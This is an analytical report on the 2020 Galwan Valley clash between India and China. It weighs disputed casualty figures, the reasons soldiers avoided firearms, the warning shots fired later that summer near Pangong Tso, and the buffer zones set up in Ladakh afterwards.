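| Who attacked first | Chinese troops, in a planned action | Indian troops, who attacked Chinese soldiers coming to negotiate |

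Both accounts say that the Chinese had put something up and that the Indians objected to it. India's statement of 20 June says that Chinese troops turned violent "when this attempt was foiled", so Indian soldiers had acted against the structure before the worst of the fighting. Zhao's claim that they tore down tents is therefore believable. Whether they were entitled to do so depends on where the LAC runs. Both governments insist that this is clear, but they disagree about where it is.

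India's own statements also weakened its case. On 17 June, Jaishankar told Wang that the structure was "on our side of the LAC". Two days later Prime Minister Narendra Modi told a meeting of party leaders that no outsider was inside Indian territory in Ladakh, and within hours China publicly claimed the valley, Scroll.in reported. Modi's office said he had meant to praise the soldiers who foiled the Chinese attempt. The Indian statement of 20 June placed the structures "just across the LAC", a vaguer phrase that can mean the same thing as Jaishankar's.

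Nobody has documented the first blow. Neither government's account gives coordinates for the tents or quotes a text of the 6 June agreement. Chinese media broadcast the best-known film of a confrontation as if it came from 15 June, but it was clearly shot in daylight, as Klan's researchers note, and the fatal fight happened at night. They think it shows an earlier scuffle on 6 June, though the date is a guess. About 80 Chinese soldiers came that day to dismantle the Indian footbridge, and nearly 100 Indians defended it.

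India's charge that China planned the attack has some outside support. According to an American intelligence assessment, General Zhao Zongqi, head of China's Western Theater Command, authorised it to "teach India a lesson". Paul Shinkman reported the assessment in the American magazine U.S. News, and CCAS, an Indian research centre, summarises his report. The Wire's *China Planned Galwan Valley Incident, Says US Congressional Panel Report* reports that the U.S.-China commission came to a similar view later in 2020. The commission noted that shortly before the clash, China's defence minister had urged the use of force to stabilise the country's borders.

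This evidence is at best suggestive. The timing does not prove that anyone ordered the clash, and the American assessment is not public. The nail-studded clubs show preparation for a fight, but after the brawls in May any sensible commander would have expected another and equipped his men for it, even without planning to start one on a particular night.

### How many Chinese soldiers died?

India's figure of 20 dead is solid. The army announced it within a day, the families held funerals, and nobody seriously disputes it.

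China said nothing about its own dead for eight months. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *China confirms four died in June clash on India border* (2021), on 19 February 2021 it named four soldiers who had "sacrificed themselves" fighting an unnamed "foreign military". These four deaths are certain, because a government has no reason to invent its own losses, but it might well have reasons to leave some out. The Free Press Journal's *American intelligence believes 35 Chinese soldiers killed, Beijing 'humiliated by casualty'* quotes a comment that China published its casualties from the 1962 war only in 1994, in an internal history. The day after the 2021 announcement, according to Klan, a journalist with 2.5 million followers on the social network Weibo lost his post at a Chinese newspaper for questioning the number. Punishing him made the official figure harder to check, but it is not evidence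 for any other figure.

The three best-known higher estimates are much weaker than their precision suggests.

The figure of 35 comes second-hand from American intelligence. Shinkman attributed it to one unnamed source familiar with an assessment, and reported it as 35 deaths, including one senior officer. But Indian officials who cited the same intelligence said it might combine the dead with the seriously wounded, according to Rediff's *35 Chinese soldiers killed in LAC clash* (2020), whose headline omits this caveat. Shinkman also reported that both sides had agreed to disarm for the meeting at which the fight broke out, whereas Jaishankar said the Indian soldiers were carrying arms. If Shinkman's source was wrong about that, the source could also have been wrong about the toll.

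The figure of 45 appeared in February 2021 in an article by TASS, the Russian state news agency, about the withdrawal of troops from the border. TASS gave it as the number of Chinese killed in the clashes of May and June together, according to ThePrint's *45 Chinese soldiers killed in Galwan clash June last year* (2021). A Russian diplomat soon said that TASS had copied an unverified Indian number, and TASS acknowledged this, so the figure is not independent evidence, though many readers took it for a Russian intelligence estimate. Indian numbers of about that size had been circulating since 16 June 2020, when the Indian news agency ANI reported 43 Chinese casualties, citing unnamed sources. That number included the injured, as the fact-checkers at Alt News pointed out when journalists began reporting it as 43 deaths.

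The figure of 41 Chinese deaths, usually credited to The Klaxon, is based on a claim by Klan's anonymous researchers. They cite "several Weibo users" as saying that at least 38 Chinese soldiers drowned, and adding the three who died in the fighting gives 41. Klan's article does not state that total. It is quite possible that others besides Wang drowned, since the men were crossing a fast river in the dark. But the deleted document describes Wang pushing four comrades safely ashore, and nothing in it supports 38 deaths.

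In September 2020, India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that Indian soldiers had "inflicted costs including casualties on the Chinese side", but he gave no number. His statement supports the claim that China suffered casualties, which China has since admitted, but it does not show whether four or forty Chinese soldiers died.

HKBU Fact Check (2022) found that a photograph circulated as showing the coffins of Chinese soldiers killed at Galwan dates from 2010 and shows victims of a wildfire in Sichuan. An Indian commentary republished by CLAWS (2026), a military think tank in New Delhi, accuses Beijing of a cover-up but concedes that the higher estimates remain unverified. China may well have lost more than four soldiers, but there is no good basis for choosing 35, 41 or 45.

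## Why did nobody open fire?

Soldiers at Galwan broke a broad rule against using force but followed a narrower one against opening fire. Article IV of the 2005 Protocol forbids any use of force in a face-off, but hundreds of men fought there for hours. Nobody fired a shot, which was consistent with Article VI of the 1996 Agreement, which forbids opening fire near the LAC.

Officials and analysts have offered five explanations for why nobody opened fire. Soldiers may have been obeying the agreements, or following drill and standing orders. Darkness and crowding may have made shooting impractical. Commanders may have feared a bigger battle on the spot, or nuclear weapons may have made both governments careful. Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a general who fears a war may forbid his soldiers to shoot, and they may follow the order without thinking about war.

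### Obedience to the agreements

Jaishankar gave this explanation three days after the clash. The South China Morning Post also credits the 1996 Agreement, as does *At a Crossroads?* (2020), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Toby Dalton and Tong Zhao on nuclear relations between the two countries. The paper makes the point in half a sentence and doesn't argue for it.

Respect for the agreements is a poor explanation for why soldiers held their fire, because the agreements also banned the use of force, and the soldiers used it. They may have known the ban on opening fire much better than the other clauses because their officers had drilled them in it, but then the training explains their restraint better than the agreements do.

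Indian critics attacked Jaishankar's explanation on other grounds. Some of those cited by Firstpost asked why soldiers should keep to a treaty while the other side was bludgeoning them to death. The Free Press Journal's *Indian soldiers were carrying firearms but did not use them* reported that military experts thought something was amiss, because they would expect the commanding officer to decide whether to open fire. These are good reasons to think the soldiers need not have obeyed the ban, but they don't show that the soldiers ignored it.

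### Drill and standing orders

The Indian army's standing order against using weapons in "normal" face-offs, as Bhatia quotes it, does not mention a treaty. In Free Malaysia Today's *India, China exchanged gunshots last week in ‘most intense’ faceoff* (2020), Hooda, the retired general, described an arrangement under which troops carried few firearms on patrol in contested areas. According to ThePrint's sources, some soldiers who did carry rifles had not loaded them. Having to load a rifle before firing gives a soldier a moment to reconsider and his officer a chance to stop him.

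Soldiers showed the same restraint in places far apart and under different commanders, as we would expect if drill explains it. They fought with fists and stones at Pangong Tso in August 2017 and again in May 2020, and five days later at Naku La, at the other end of the Himalayas. Nobody fired in any of these fights. The last deadly shooting on the border had been in 1975, before most of the soldiers at Galwan were born.

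The clubs are the best evidence that the restraint was more than an accident of that night. The Sunday Guardian, an Indian newspaper, accuses the PLA of exploiting India's restraint by using weapons other than firearms. The accusation is one-sided, but an officer who sends men with clubs against opponents who carry rifles must be fairly confident that the opponents won't shoot. So whether the PLA soldiers brought nail-studded clubs or only steel pipes and sticks, their officers expected, before the fight began, that the no-fire rule would hold.

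The orders are weaker evidence than they first appear. If Bhatia is right that Galwan was not a normal face-off, the soldiers' orders allowed them to shoot, so something else, perhaps habit, must have stopped them. The orders Bhatia quoted were also Indian, so they don't show what PLA officers had told their men.

Accounts of a later confrontation give some idea of how high up the Indian chain of command the decision to fire was made. About two months after Galwan, Chinese tanks advanced towards Indian positions near Pangong Tso. General Naravane, then the army chief, had orders not to open fire "till cleared from the very top", according to The Caravan's *Naravane's Moment of Truth*, which draws on his unpublished memoir. But he says in NDTV's *Ex Army Chief General MM Naravane Denies Being Abandoned During China Face-Off* that he had full authority to fire if the situation warranted it.

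The two accounts are compatible if the government lifted the restriction when Naravane asked for orders. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi says that, according to the memoir, the answer was to do what he thought right. Frontier India's *What General Naravane’s Memoir Reveals About India’s 2020 China Crisis*, a secondary source, reports that Naravane then held his fire because he feared the fighting would escalate. This evidence concerns a general who had time to make telephone calls, and it may not apply to a soldier in a brawl.

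### Darkness, crowding and surprise

Bhatia's explanation for the restraint is mostly physical. He argues that the two sides were in such close contact that nobody could have fired without endangering his own comrades. The ridge, which he compares to a knife edge, had little room, and men were falling off it. This explanation is convincing for soldiers in the middle of the crush, especially in near-total darkness.

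The conditions are a less convincing explanation for everyone else. If they alone had prevented shooting, someone should have fired when they eased, and there must have been many such moments while hundreds of men fought for hours. The men throwing stones from the heights above Colonel Babu's position were some way from the crush. The Indian reinforcements came from a post about three kilometres away and had time to load. Anyone could have fired into the air without a clear target, yet neither government has reported even a warning shot.

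If one army started the clash deliberately, surprise can explain only the other's restraint. If the Chinese planned an ambush, as Bhatia believes, they chose the time and place and still didn't use guns. The same applies to the Indians if they attacked first, as Beijing says. Joshi calls the clash "likely inadvertent" in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China-India Brief #264* (2026). If so, it may have surprised both sides, but the surprise would have worn off well before the fighting ended.

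Close fighting had not prevented gunfire in the past, either. At Cho La in 1967, a scuffle ended in mortar fire.

### Fear of a larger battle

By June 2020 both armies had far more men nearby than the 600 who fought. That month Petr Topychkanov of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cited Indian media reports that China had 3,400 troops in the Galwan Valley and 3,600 around Pangong Tso. India deployed forces to "mirror" them. Joshi also says that India's build-up matched China's but did not exceed it. An officer who ordered his men to shoot could not have assumed that the other side would lose quickly or that the fight would stay small. Narasimhan, the retired Indian general, said that small-arms fire could have led to artillery fire.

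If commanders feared a larger battle, we would expect them to have also avoided other steps that might lead to one. Consistent with this, neither army used artillery or attacked elsewhere on the border in revenge, and major generals were negotiating within two days.

A soldier on the ridge being beaten with rods by several others was unlikely to be thinking about the artillery balance. Fear of a larger battle probably mattered more beforehand, because it gave senior officers a reason to issue strict orders and make sure soldiers followed them.

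Obvious danger does not always restrain even commanders. The danger was just as obvious at Nathu La in 1967, and the two armies still used artillery. Topychkanov makes a similar point about the missiles both countries have moved towards the Himalayas, including Indian BrahMos cruise missiles in Arunachal Pradesh. These missiles may discourage an army from escalating, but they are also meant for use if talks fail.

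### Nuclear weapons and the stability–instability paradox

Some analysts think soldiers fought with clubs because their governments have nuclear weapons. The Korea Times (2020) suggests that deterrence theorists might take the use of bare hands and clubs as evidence that each side knew the danger of escalation. Others have applied the stability–instability paradox to the clash. This is the idea that nuclear weapons may deter large wars while making small fights seem safer.

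The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely, according to Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*. Scholars usually cite the American political scientist Glenn Snyder's 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror" for this idea.

Snyder's argument is about two states that can each retaliate with nuclear weapons even after a surprise nuclear attack. Neither can gain by starting a nuclear war, so nuclear war is unlikely. But neither can credibly threaten to answer a tank invasion with nuclear weapons, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. The state with the stronger army can then use it with less fear. Snyder wrote that when neither side can disarm the other and both know it, they will be "less inhibited about initiating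 conventional war" and about using nuclear weapons in a limited way. Kurita quotes this passage in *Revisiting Strategic Stability* and explains that Western strategists feared a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. But the invasion never came, and many Americans believed that their nuclear weapons had helped deter it.

The paradox can also work in reverse. Pakistan has a weaker army than India but has repeatedly backed or launched limited attacks on Indian territory. Snyder expects small fights when nuclear escalation is unlikely, but Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argues that this cannot explain Pakistan's behavior, because if nuclear war were unlikely, India could safely hit back with its whole army. In his view, Pakistan can take the risk because a full-scale war might well turn nuclear, which makes India hold back.

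China and India are closer to Snyder's case. China is not the weaker side, and few people expect a fight on the border to turn nuclear. Dalton and Zhao reviewed Chinese writing on the subject and interviewed a dozen Chinese academics, researchers and officers in the autumn of 2019. These experts were generally confident that the two countries could keep even a large conflict under control. Snyder's argument depends on such confidence, but nobody has shown that it led the PLA to push forward in 2020.

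The scholarship on China and India is thin, and it is divided on whether the paradox is at work there:

- Rajesh Basrur, in RSIS's *China-India* (2020), sees a modified version, in which nuclear rivals avoid major conventional wars as well as nuclear ones but keep having smaller fights. He cites a study that counted two border incidents in 2003–05 and sixteen in 2012–14.
- Dalton and Zhao write that nuclear deterrence "has not been a main or even secondary feature" of the relationship.
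- Yuan (2022), in *External and Domestic Drivers of Nuclear Trilemma in Southern Asia*, observes that the 2020 clashes barely raised fears of nuclear escalation, whereas every major conflict between India and Pakistan since 1998 has done so.
- *Sticks and Stones*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, argues that pressure to maintain the status quo at the border overcame the effect of nuclear deterrence.

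Basrur's count fits the paradox, but it fits the road-building of those years just as well, since better roads brought more patrols into contact.

The paradox, if it is at work on this border, helps to explain why soldiers fought but not why they didn't use guns. Basrur's own examples of limited fighting between nuclear rivals include the 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict, the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, and small-arms fire between those two countries. Soldiers used guns in all three. He treats the absence of shots in June 2020 as a sign of nuclear caution, but adds that major clashes would be unlikely even if soldiers did start shooting. If he is right, a few rifle shots at Galwan would have carried little nuclear risk, even though nuclear weapons may well have given both governments a reason to avoid a war.

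### Did the ban cause the restraint?

Article VI may have caused the restraint, or it may only have described what soldiers were already doing. Several kinds of evidence could help show whether someone would have fired at Galwan without the written ban.

| Evidence | What would suggest that the ban caused the restraint | What would suggest that it only described it | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
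| Orders | Officers told their men not to fire because of the 1996 Agreement | Officers gave other reasons, such as the risk of escalation | The Indian order that Bhatia quotes gives no reason |
| Testimony | Soldiers remember wanting to shoot and stopping because of the ban | Soldiers remember having no clear shot, or never considering it | Jaishankar and Bhatia offer explanations, but neither was there |
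| Conduct before 1996 | Soldiers often shot at each other until the ban | Soldiers had largely stopped already | No soldier died in a clash between late 1975 and 1996 |
| Changes to the rules | Shots follow when a government loosens its orders | Soldiers behave as before | India loosened its orders after Galwan, and shots followed within three months |

The timing suggests that the treaty was not the only reason for restraint. Before the governments wrote the ban, soldiers had gone 21 years without killing one another in a clash, even during the long standoff at Sumdorong Chu that began in 1986. But restraint was easier in those years because patrols met less often.

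The shots fired in late summer 2020 are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because more than India's orders had changed. The two armies had just lost at least 24 men between them and were competing for high ground with tanks close by, so soldiers might have fired under the old orders too.

The most useful evidence would be accounts from the men who fought, including the ten Indians the Chinese captured, and the orders that PLA officers gave that evening. Without this evidence, the most likely explanation is that habit and training kept most of the soldiers from shooting, and that the crush of bodies prevented some of the others from doing so. The treaty probably mattered less that night than in the years before the clash. Training soldiers not to shoot is risky unless the other army does the same, and the written ban gave each side some reason to expect that the other would.

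### One night is a small sample

Galwan does not show that the no-fire rule was strong. If one frightened soldier had fired and others had joined in, people would now remember Galwan as a battle or the start of a war, and nobody would be studying it as an example of restraint. The fighting at Nathu La also began with an altercation, but it escalated, and people remember it as a battle. Any estimate of how often restraint holds has to include such cases.

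Comparing 1967 with 2020 does not isolate the effect of the ban. Between those years India acquired nuclear weapons, and trade between the two countries grew to $90 billion by 2018, according to Basrur. Either change could have made the governments more careful.

The four known brawls up to June 2020 (two at Pangong Tso, one at Naku La and one at Galwan) passed without a shot, but four are too few to show that the no-firearms rules are reliable. As a rough calculation, suppose that each brawl had the same chance of ending in gunfire, independently of the others. If that chance was one in two, all four would pass without gunfire only about 6 per cent of the time, so the real risk was probably lower. If it was one in five, this would happen about 41 per cent of the time, so the record is quite compatible with rules that fail in one brawl in five. Galwan was by far the most violent of the four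 and may have come closer to gunfire than the others.

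## How did shots come to be fired in August and September 2020?

Indian and Chinese soldiers fired shots on at least three occasions between 30 August and about 8 September 2020, less than three months after the deaths at Galwan. Officials who described the shots said the soldiers had fired into the air, and neither government reported that anyone was hit. India had loosened its orders on firearms in June. At the end of August, before the shooting started, it occupied a line of heights south of Pangong Tso, which the PLA then tried to contest.

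### New orders after Galwan

Within days of the clash, an unnamed source told ThePrint that the commander on the ground would now decide how to counter aggression, and that he was no longer barred from "certain kinds of tactical decisions". After the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, reviewed the situation on the border with the heads of the armed forces on 21 June, Rediff's *Ladakh Clash* (2020) reported a narrower change, under which field commanders could approve the use of firearms in rare cases. ThePrint's version would seem to allow even artillery. Neither report quotes the orders, and the officials who briefed reporters had a reason to make the change sound large, because the public was angry about 20 deaths.

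Even so, the army changed its approach when it gave officers permission to shoot after Galwan. After the brawl of 5 May, it had equipped its soldiers at Pangong Tso for further brawls, with body armour, shields and fibre batons.

ThePrint's sources said India had already told China about the new rules through military and diplomatic channels, while Rediff reported that the army would probably do so soon. Chinese officials could also have read about them in the Indian press. According to CCAS, Hu Xijin, editor of the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, wrote on 22 June that the new rules seriously violated the 1996 Agreement. His claim goes too far, because Article VI forbids opening fire but doesn't forbid issuing orders that allow it.

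A day later, in Global Times' *India Lifting Arms Rules at Border Endangers Its Own Security* (2020), the Chinese scholar Lin Minwang warned that if India opened fire, China would "have no hesitation". The article also misquotes the 1996 Agreement as forbidding soldiers to "patrol" with guns near the LAC, when the treaty forbids them to hunt with guns. If the article's wording were correct, every armed patrol near the LAC, including China's, would violate the agreement.

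### The race for the heights

The Kailash Range, south of Pangong Tso, overlooks a Chinese garrison at Moldo. Both countries claim the heights, and neither had troops on them until the end of August 2020. After Galwan, Indian generals looked for ground they could seize and trade for Chinese withdrawals elsewhere. They spent nearly a month planning in secret and picked at least half a dozen places, according to ThePrint's *August 29-30, 2020*, and the government approved the plan. The units they brought in included the Special Frontier Force, which consists largely of Tibetan refugees.

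The PLA moved first, climbing two hills, Black Top and Helmet Top, on the night of 29 August and reaching the summits before the Indians. Lieutenant General Y. K. Joshi, the head of India's Northern Command (not the border analyst of the same name), suspected that they would take the neighbouring heights next. On the morning of 30 August he got permission from the army chief, General M. M. Naravane, and sent troops up Mukhpari, Rezang La and Rechin La in daylight. StratNews Global's *Why Kailash Range Operation Was Planned And Executed* gives this sequence and adds that Indian soldiers also climbed above the Chinese positions at Finger 4, north of the lake. By the afternoon of 31 August, opposing tanks were only 50 metres apart in some places.

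Caixin's *Chinese Military Demands India Withdraw ‘Illegally Trespassing’ Troops* (2020) reported that a PLA spokesman, Zhang Shuili, demanded that day that India withdraw the troops who had "illegally trespassed" across the LAC. India denied crossing it. But General Joshi later told StratNews Global that his men had occupied Rezang La "purposely to push the negotiations", so India was doing more than guarding its own side. The operation seems to have given India something to bargain with, although the two armies took almost six more months to withdraw from the lake.

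Soldiers fired the first known shots on 30 August, at Mukhpari. Naravane writes in his memoir that the PLA fired two rounds and the Indians three, and that the press missed the exchange because it was so small. His account of the three Indian rounds is credible because it embarrasses his own side. But in a statement on 8 September, published by the Embassy of India, Cairo, as *Situation in Eastern Ladakh* (2020), India insisted that "at no stage" had its army used aggressive means, "including firing". The same statement condemned the PLA for firing into the air, which weakens any defence that warning shots are not aggressive.

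### Four tanks below Rechin La

An Indian news agency released excerpts from Naravane's memoir, *Four Stars of Destiny*, in December 2023. ThePrint's *‘Nearing breaking point’* reproduces his account of the evening of 31 August almost by the clock:

- **8:15 pm.** General Joshi telephoned to report that four Chinese tanks, with infantry, were climbing the track to Rechin La. The Indians had fired an illuminating round as a warning, without effect. Naravane needed clearance from above to open fire, so he called the defence minister, the foreign minister, the national security adviser and the chief of defence staff to ask what he should do.
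- **9:10 pm.** The tanks were less than a kilometre from the top. At 9:25 Naravane again asked the defence minister for clear directions.
- **10:00 pm.** Naravane told the minister and the national security adviser about messages exchanged over a hotline with the PLA commander, Major General Liu Lin. The proposal was that both sides stop moving and that local commanders meet at the pass at 9:30 the next morning.
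- **10:10 pm.** The tanks were moving again and were about 500 metres away. Joshi said that only artillery would stop them, and that his guns were ready.
- **10:30 pm.** The defence minister called back. He had spoken to the prime minister, who considered it "purely a military decision", and Naravane should do whatever he thought appropriate.

Naravane decided against using the artillery. He told Joshi that India could not be the first to fire, because that would give China an excuse to escalate and call India the aggressor. Instead he had a few Indian tanks drive onto the forward slope of the pass and point their guns down at the Chinese. The Chinese tanks, which were lighter, stopped within a few hundred metres of the top.

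ThePrint credits the hotline with averting a war. Naravane's timings make this doubtful, because the Chinese tanks were moving again ten minutes after he had passed on the proposal to stop. The messages may have brought about a pause, but Naravane says the Indian tanks ended the advance. China has not given a public account of that night.

The two reconstructions in ThePrint also differ on whether anyone fired a gun that evening. The excerpts mention only the illuminating round. According to ThePrint's later article, which relies partly on unnamed defence sources, the Chinese fired into the air first and the Indians responded with a rocket and several rounds, also as warnings. If that is right, there were four shooting incidents, not three, but the sources may have confused events from two different days.

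### What orders did Naravane have?

The memoir became a political scandal in India at the start of 2026. In its January article, The Caravan argued that Naravane's superiors had given him no clear directive while the tanks advanced. When the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi tried to read from the memoir in parliament, ministers objected that it was unpublished. Eight members of parliament were suspended after the resulting disruption, and the police opened a case over reports that Gandhi had obtained the manuscript, according to Business Today's *This is the status* (2026). The defence ministry has still not cleared the book, according to New Lines Magazine's *Penguin India's About-Face on Sonia Gandhi's Memoir Fits a Pattern*.

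In ThePrint's *Why Rahul Gandhi wasn’t allowed to read an excerpt*, Amitabh Dubey, a member of Gandhi's opposition Congress party, accuses Prime Minister Modi of leaving the army chief waiting for more than two hours and then handing him a decision about war that belonged to the government. Naravane rejected this account a few months later, in NDTV's *Ex-Army Chief Denies Being "Abandoned" During China Face-Off*. He said that his orders had been unambiguous and that the answer had given him complete freedom to act, which he took as a sign of the government's confidence in the army.

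Nobody in this quarrel disputes what was said on the 10:30 call. But "unambiguous" is hard to reconcile with the memoir, in which Naravane asks everyone he can reach for his orders and then writes that he "had been handed a hot potato". The memoir is probably the better guide to how the evening felt, because he wrote it before the scandal and gave the interview while the ministry was still deciding whether to release his book.

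Naravane's accounts also differ on when troops could shoot without asking permission. In the passage of the memoir that Dubey quotes, a detachment could open fire as a last resort if its physical security was at stake, and no other detachment could join in. In the NDTV interview, Naravane said soldiers could also fire to protect "the safety of their positions". The narrower rule fits his behaviour as army chief better. Under the broader one, the men at Rechin La could arguably have fired at the tanks on their own authority, and it is not obvious why he would have spent two hours on the telephone.

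If so, the June change was smaller than the press had reported. General Joshi said in 2021 that the army had "an absolutely free hand" after Galwan (Odisha Bytes, *India And China Were On The Brink Of War*). Yet on 31 August both he and the army chief above him had to ask before using artillery. Indian soldiers had gained a right to shoot in self-defence, or had an existing one confirmed, but the government kept the decision on any larger use of force until the call at 10:30.

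### The shots of 7 and 8 September

The PLA kept trying to dislodge the Indians. At about 6 pm on 7 September, three teams of armed Chinese soldiers approached three of the heights between Rezang La and Rechin La, according to Indian sources quoted by ThePrint. The Indians warned them to stay away, and at one height a group of about 40 Chinese soldiers fired into the air. Sources told Orissa Post that the group fired 10 to 15 rounds and also carried rods, spears and clubs, and that the Indians used no firearms.

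China gave the opposite account. The PLA said, in a statement carried in Global Times' *Chinese troops forced to take countermeasures against Indian military provocation* (2020), that Indian troops had crossed the LAC and fired warning shots at a Chinese patrol that was about to negotiate. Beijing had also described its soldiers at Galwan as coming to negotiate. The PLA said its troops had then taken "countermeasures", and it demanded that India find and punish whoever had fired. DW's *India and China trade blame over border shots* (2020) noted that the PLA did not say whether the countermeasures included shooting.

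There is no independent evidence about who fired first that evening. India's denial became somewhat less credible when Naravane admitted to the rounds fired on 30 August, and China did not deny in its statement that its soldiers fired. Both sides may have fired. Each government said the other side's shots were meant to warn or intimidate, and neither accused the other of trying to kill.

The heaviest firing came on the north shore of Pangong Tso, and neither government announced it. The Quint's *India, China Fired 100-200 Warning Shots in LAC Before Moscow Meet* dates it to 8 September. An Indian official quoted in The Hans India's *100-200 shots fired before Moscow Pact* said soldiers fired 100 to 200 rounds on the ridgeline where Fingers 3 and 4 meet, with the two forces about 300 metres apart.

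According to that official, both armies fired. Daily Excelsior's *Chinese troops fired warning shots in air at north bank of Pangong* cites sources who blamed only the Chinese, saying they fired while walking away from an Indian position. NDTV's *India, China Fired 100-200 'Warning Shots' At Pangong In Early September* (2020) reports that the incident happened while Indian soldiers were setting up a post overlooking the Chinese. All of these accounts come from Indian sources, yet they differ on who was advancing.

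### The Moscow statement

The two governments were talking throughout. Besides the hotline, they had three regular channels, which Chadha ranks by seniority: ministers set the framework, a working group of diplomats and officers works out the steps, and senior commanders carry them out on the ground. Talking did not immediately stop the shooting. Zhang and Mo (2020) note in *PLA responds after shots fired at border area* that the defence ministers met in Moscow and agreed to calm the border three days before the shots of 7 September. After those shots, China protested through diplomatic and military channels.

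On 10 September the foreign ministers, Jaishankar and Wang Yi, also met in Moscow and agreed on five points. They agreed that the situation was in neither side's interest and that their troops should keep talking, "quickly disengage" and keep a proper distance, according to the Embassy of India, Cairo's *Joint Press Statement* (2020). They promised to abide by all existing border agreements and avoid anything that could escalate matters. The Arunachal Times noted that they set no timetable.

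The joint statement does not mention gunfire. Wang's demand to "stop firing" appears in China's separate account of the meeting, reported in Global Times' *China, India reach 5-point consensus to de-escalate border tension* (2020). But the existing agreements include the 1996 ban on opening fire, which has no exception for warning shots. The ministers therefore restored the old rule in full on paper, although India did not announce that it was withdrawing its new orders.

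In a Reuters report of 16 September, carried by Free Malaysia Today, Indian officials said that the border had been calmer since the Moscow meeting, though no troops had pulled back. The meeting was part of the reason. The race for the heights was also largely over by then, so the soldiers had fewer positions to contest.

### Did the rule collapse or change?

On one reading, the no-fire rule collapsed during these ten days and luck prevented a battle. The number of rounds fired rose from five on 30 August to perhaps 15 on 7 September and at least 100 the next day. Swarajya's *We Were Absolutely On The Brink Of Armed Conflict With China* quotes General Joshi as saying the two countries had been "absolutely on the brink" of armed conflict. On 31 August, whether a battle began depended on whether one general accepted his subordinate's advice to use artillery. Naravane told NDTV that any claim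 about how far things could have escalated is conjecture. That is fair, but at the time he took the risk seriously enough to ask himself whether he wanted to start a war.

The other reading, which explains the shooting better, is that the rule changed from "no firing" to "no firing at people", and that soldiers followed the new version. Soldiers 300 metres apart are within rifle range of each other, and if they had been aiming to hit, 100 to 200 rounds would very probably have killed or wounded somebody. One of the officials who spoke to Reuters said that in all three incidents the soldiers had fired into the air "and not at each other thankfully". This happened on both shores of the lake and, if Naravane is right about Mukhpari, both armies did it.

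Naravane's reasoning on 31 August also fits this reading. He knew soldiers on both sides had fired the day before, yet he still spoke of not being the first to fire. He evidently saw a few rifle shots as different in kind from shelling a column of tanks.

But neither government announced such a rule, and each condemned the other's warning shots as a breach of the agreements. Three or four incidents in ten days are also too few to show that the new limit would have lasted. It was harder to keep than the old one, because any soldier can hear a shot, but a soldier on a dark ridge can't easily tell whether it was aimed at the sky or at him. If a stray round had wounded an Indian soldier, Indian orders would have allowed his detachment to fire back at the Chinese troops. Restraint probably explains why so many shots hurt nobody, but the soldiers were also lucky that no one mistook a warning for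 an attack.

Hooda, the retired Indian general, said in the same Reuters report that there was now too much distrust for the armies to go back to patrolling with few firearms. He said they should talk about preventing a conflict instead of "peace and tranquillity".

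## How has the border been managed since 2020?

Since the 2020 clashes, India and China have relied less on rules about what soldiers may do when they meet and more on keeping them apart. They withdrew troops from four stretches of the LAC in Ladakh, and in October 2024 they arranged patrols in two more so that the armies would not meet. Neither government has reported a death in a border clash since Galwan. But several hundred soldiers fought with clubs at Yangtse, in Arunachal Pradesh, in December 2022, and by the summer of 2026 the press was again reporting face-offs in that state.

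### Buffer zones in Ladakh

The two armies first used the new method at Galwan in July 2020. They disengaged, moving troops back from close contact without sending the reinforcements home. They also agreed to stop patrolling the ground between them for the time being, which made it a buffer zone. By September 2022 they had done the same at Pangong Tso, Gogra and Hot Springs.

The Jamestown Foundation's *The Long Shadow of the 1962 War and the China-India Border Dispute* gives a width for each zone. The Vivekananda International Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, gives somewhat different estimates and warns against expecting exact ones, because terrain features mark the zones' edges. The Quint lists the numbered patrolling points that Indian soldiers can no longer visit.

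| Place | Withdrawal | Width, Jamestown Foundation | Width, Vivekananda International Foundation | Patrol access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galwan Valley | July 2020 | 3 km | about 4 km | India lost Point 14, where the fatal clash happened |
| Pangong Tso | February 2021 | 10 km | about 8 km on the north shore | Neither army patrols between Fingers 3 and 8 |
| Gogra | August 2021 | 3.5 km | 5 km | India lost Points 15, 16, 17 and 17A here and at Hot Springs |
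| Hot Springs | September 2022 | 3.5 km | no estimate | See Gogra |

Limits on where troops may be are easier to check than limits on how they may use force. Nobody has established who struck first at Galwan, but a tent in an empty valley stays visible for days. In *Stabilising the Line of Actual Control*, Hooda (2023), a retired general, notes that troops on the north and south shores of Pangong Tso can easily see violations on the opposite shore. He recommends buffer zones only for small areas that both armies can watch constantly, and suggests adding drones and fixed cameras.

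In most places, India lost more patrolling ground to the buffer zones than China did, although a defence ministry official told the Jamestown Foundation that both sides had retreated by equal distances. In the imaginary valley described earlier, Indian patrols went as far as kilometre 12 and Chinese patrols as far as kilometre 8. Suppose the PLA advances to kilometre 6, the Indians stop it there, and each army withdraws two kilometres. The buffer zone then runs from kilometre 4 to kilometre 8. Chinese patrols can still go as far as they did before the advance. Indian patrols lose the zone and the four kilometres beyond it, which they could reach only by crossing the zone.

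The Vivekananda International Foundation replies that the zones also keep PLA patrols from reaching the line that China claims. This is true, but China gave up less if those patrols had rarely gone that far.

The withdrawal at Pangong Tso was more even. According to Hooda, Indian patrols went to Finger 8 before 2020 and the PLA came up to Finger 4, so both armies gave up ground they had used. India also left the Kailash heights, which it had occupied in August 2020 as a bargaining chip. It did so before China had agreed to anything at Depsang, where India had lost far more. The Jamestown Foundation reports an Indian official's estimate from August 2020 that about 1,000 square kilometres of Ladakh had come under Chinese control, around 900 of them at Depsang.

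In January 2023, P. D. Nitya, the senior police officer in Leh, reported that Indian forces no longer had a presence at 26 of the 65 patrolling points between the Karakoram Pass and Chumur (NDTV, *India Has Lost Presence In 26 Of 65 Patrol Points*, 2023). She called these places "informal buffer zones" and warned that China might later claim them (Scroll, *India has lost access to 26 of 65 patrolling points*). The total overstates what India gave up by agreement because, as The Quint explains, the PLA was blocking the way to some of the points, most prominently at a junction on the route into Depsang.

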